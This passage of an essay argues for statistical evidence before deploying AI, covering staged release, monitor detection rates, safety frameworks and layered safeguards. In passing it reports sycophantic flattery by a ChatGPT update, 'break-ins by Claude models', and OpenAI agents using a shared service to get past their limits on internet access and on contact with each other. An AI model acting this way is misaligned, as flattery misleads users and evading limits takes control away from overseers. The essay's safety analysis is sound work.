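These are minimum times. If the harm takes a month to appear, the company has to wait another month after the last of the 600,000 conversations. If the harm depends more on the person than on the conversation, as it might for someone prone to psychosis, the relevant sample size is 10,000 people rather than 600,000 conversations. With half the cases detected, the upper bound is then 6 in 10,000 people. Following the same group for longer does little to lower that bound, so the company needs to include more people.

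Counting cases is not enough to show whether a product causes harms that also occur without it, such as suicide. The company would have to give the new version to a random half of a group of users and compare how often the harm occurs in each half. ChatGPT's A/B tests already divide users this way, but in April 2025 they measured users' approval.

The detection rate is usually the least certain number. A company can estimate it by planting known examples and counting how many the monitors find, a form of positive control. Monitors tend to find the kinds of harm their designers had in mind. OpenAI has tried a broader signal, using AI models to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. It found that these conversations were about twice as likely to break its rules for model behaviour. This signal can help find unexpected faults, but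 it would tend to miss flattery, which puts people in a better mood.

Records have to be detailed enough to show what went wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. A log that records only "four failures in 50,000 decisions" doesn't show how many of the four, if any, were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such data can lead even assessors who try to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Similarly, if a chatbot suggests a hotline to someone who then stays safe, the outcome doesn't show that the suggestion was necessary.

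A company should also decide before the stage begins what would make it stop. Otherwise it can explain away each case, or fix something and start counting again. A product whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing a stage with no detected cases. If the company restarts after every failure without improving the product, the chance of at least one such stage in five attempts is 23%. A fairer rule would be to extend the stage after a detected case. In the 20-day example, one case would extend it to about 32 days. For the most serious harms, the company might instead withdraw the product after a single case.

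Companies have made few precise commitments of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria taken largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on plans to look for risks nobody had yet identified. Many used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development. The scores cover only written policies, and in practice a company may act more carefully than its policy promises.

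Outsiders also need access to incident reports. Aviation authorities require airlines to report serious incidents as well as accidents, and investigators analyse them. Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen for decades under this system, though better aircraft must have contributed too. For AI, no single company's records would have given a full account of the attack on Hugging Face or of the break-ins by Claude models.

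The speed of expansion matters as well as the size of the first stage. In the model of Bishop and colleagues, a company with a prior confidence of 92% can be 95% sure of avoiding harm for five times its past use. If the number of cars stays constant, one year without harm supports that confidence for the next five years. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, it supports that confidence for only about the next year and a half, because the growing fleet reaches five times its past use sooner. Chatbot use can grow much faster. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update within about a day, which left almost no time to learn from an early stage.

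### When one occurrence is too many

Staged release works only if we can survive the failures it reveals. With an engineered epidemic or an attack that disables a country's power supply, the first failure would already be a disaster, and detecting it would help little. A long record without disasters would not help much either. If the acceptable risk is one disaster in a billion uses, then by the rule of three we would need three billion uses without a disaster, and people would be exposed to the risk throughout.

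Confidence therefore has to come mainly from arguments made in advance, and small doubts about those arguments matter a great deal. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety analysis that puts the risk of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. Assume a 90% chance that the analysis is right, and a risk of 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The average risk is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is mistaken, so further work to improve the 1 in 10 million would be wasted.

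Strigini's remedy is a backup claim, a weaker claim that would still hold if the main one failed. If separate facts show that the risk could not exceed 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim failed, the average risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. A backup claim might be that laboratories that sell synthetic DNA would refuse orders for the DNA needed to make one.

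Independent layers of protection can help in the same way, and testers can examine each layer without causing a disaster. If an attack has to get past three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times, and they fail independently, the combined risk is 1 in a billion. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the safeguards share a weakness, so that any attack that gets past one gets past all three. That adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. For example, OpenAI's agents used the same software service to get past their limits on internet access and on contact with each other.

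Regulators in other industries have not fully solved this problem. Rules for civil aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but Western regulators accept evidence that engineers followed demanding development practices, rather than statistical proof that software meets this target. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks, including statistical testing, but usually for systems that are only one of several layers of defence. Both approaches depend on long experience of which practices work, which AI developers don't have yet. Barrett and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes.

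For some abilities, no evidence available today would justify unrestricted release. The company can remove the ability, limit who can use it, or deploy the model only where the ability cannot cause harm. If the company releases the model without any of these restrictions, it accepts a risk it cannot measure.

### Evidence for a limited use

Critics can reasonably object that standards like these would have kept many useful products off the market. Nobody could have shown before a new aircraft's first passenger flight that it would fly safely for 30 years. The people a delayed product would have helped are also easy to overlook, as the withdrawal of RotaShield illustrates.

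The aircraft example also suggests that confidence can be built in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights, while the test flights before certification might number about 1,000. Those tests could not support confidence in 62 million flights, but they could support confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft were flying. Six months without a failure then supported confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

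An AI developer can limit the kind of use as well as the amount. Each limit removes some ways of doing harm, so the developer needs evidence only about the rest. A model that drafts replies for a doctor to check needs less evidence than one that advises patients alone, and a coding agent with no internet access needs less than one that can reach other people's computers. OpenAI's decision to give the most powerful cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra only to trusted testers follows this logic.

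Limits on use have to hold in practice. People were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice before OpenAI fully recognised it, and evidence about its coding or general knowledge did not cover that use. A company that relies on limited use has to keep measuring how people use the product. If a new use becomes common, the company needs new evidence or a way to block that use. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can neither measure nor block new uses, because anyone can copy and alter the model. It would need evidence before publication for every use it cannot prevent.
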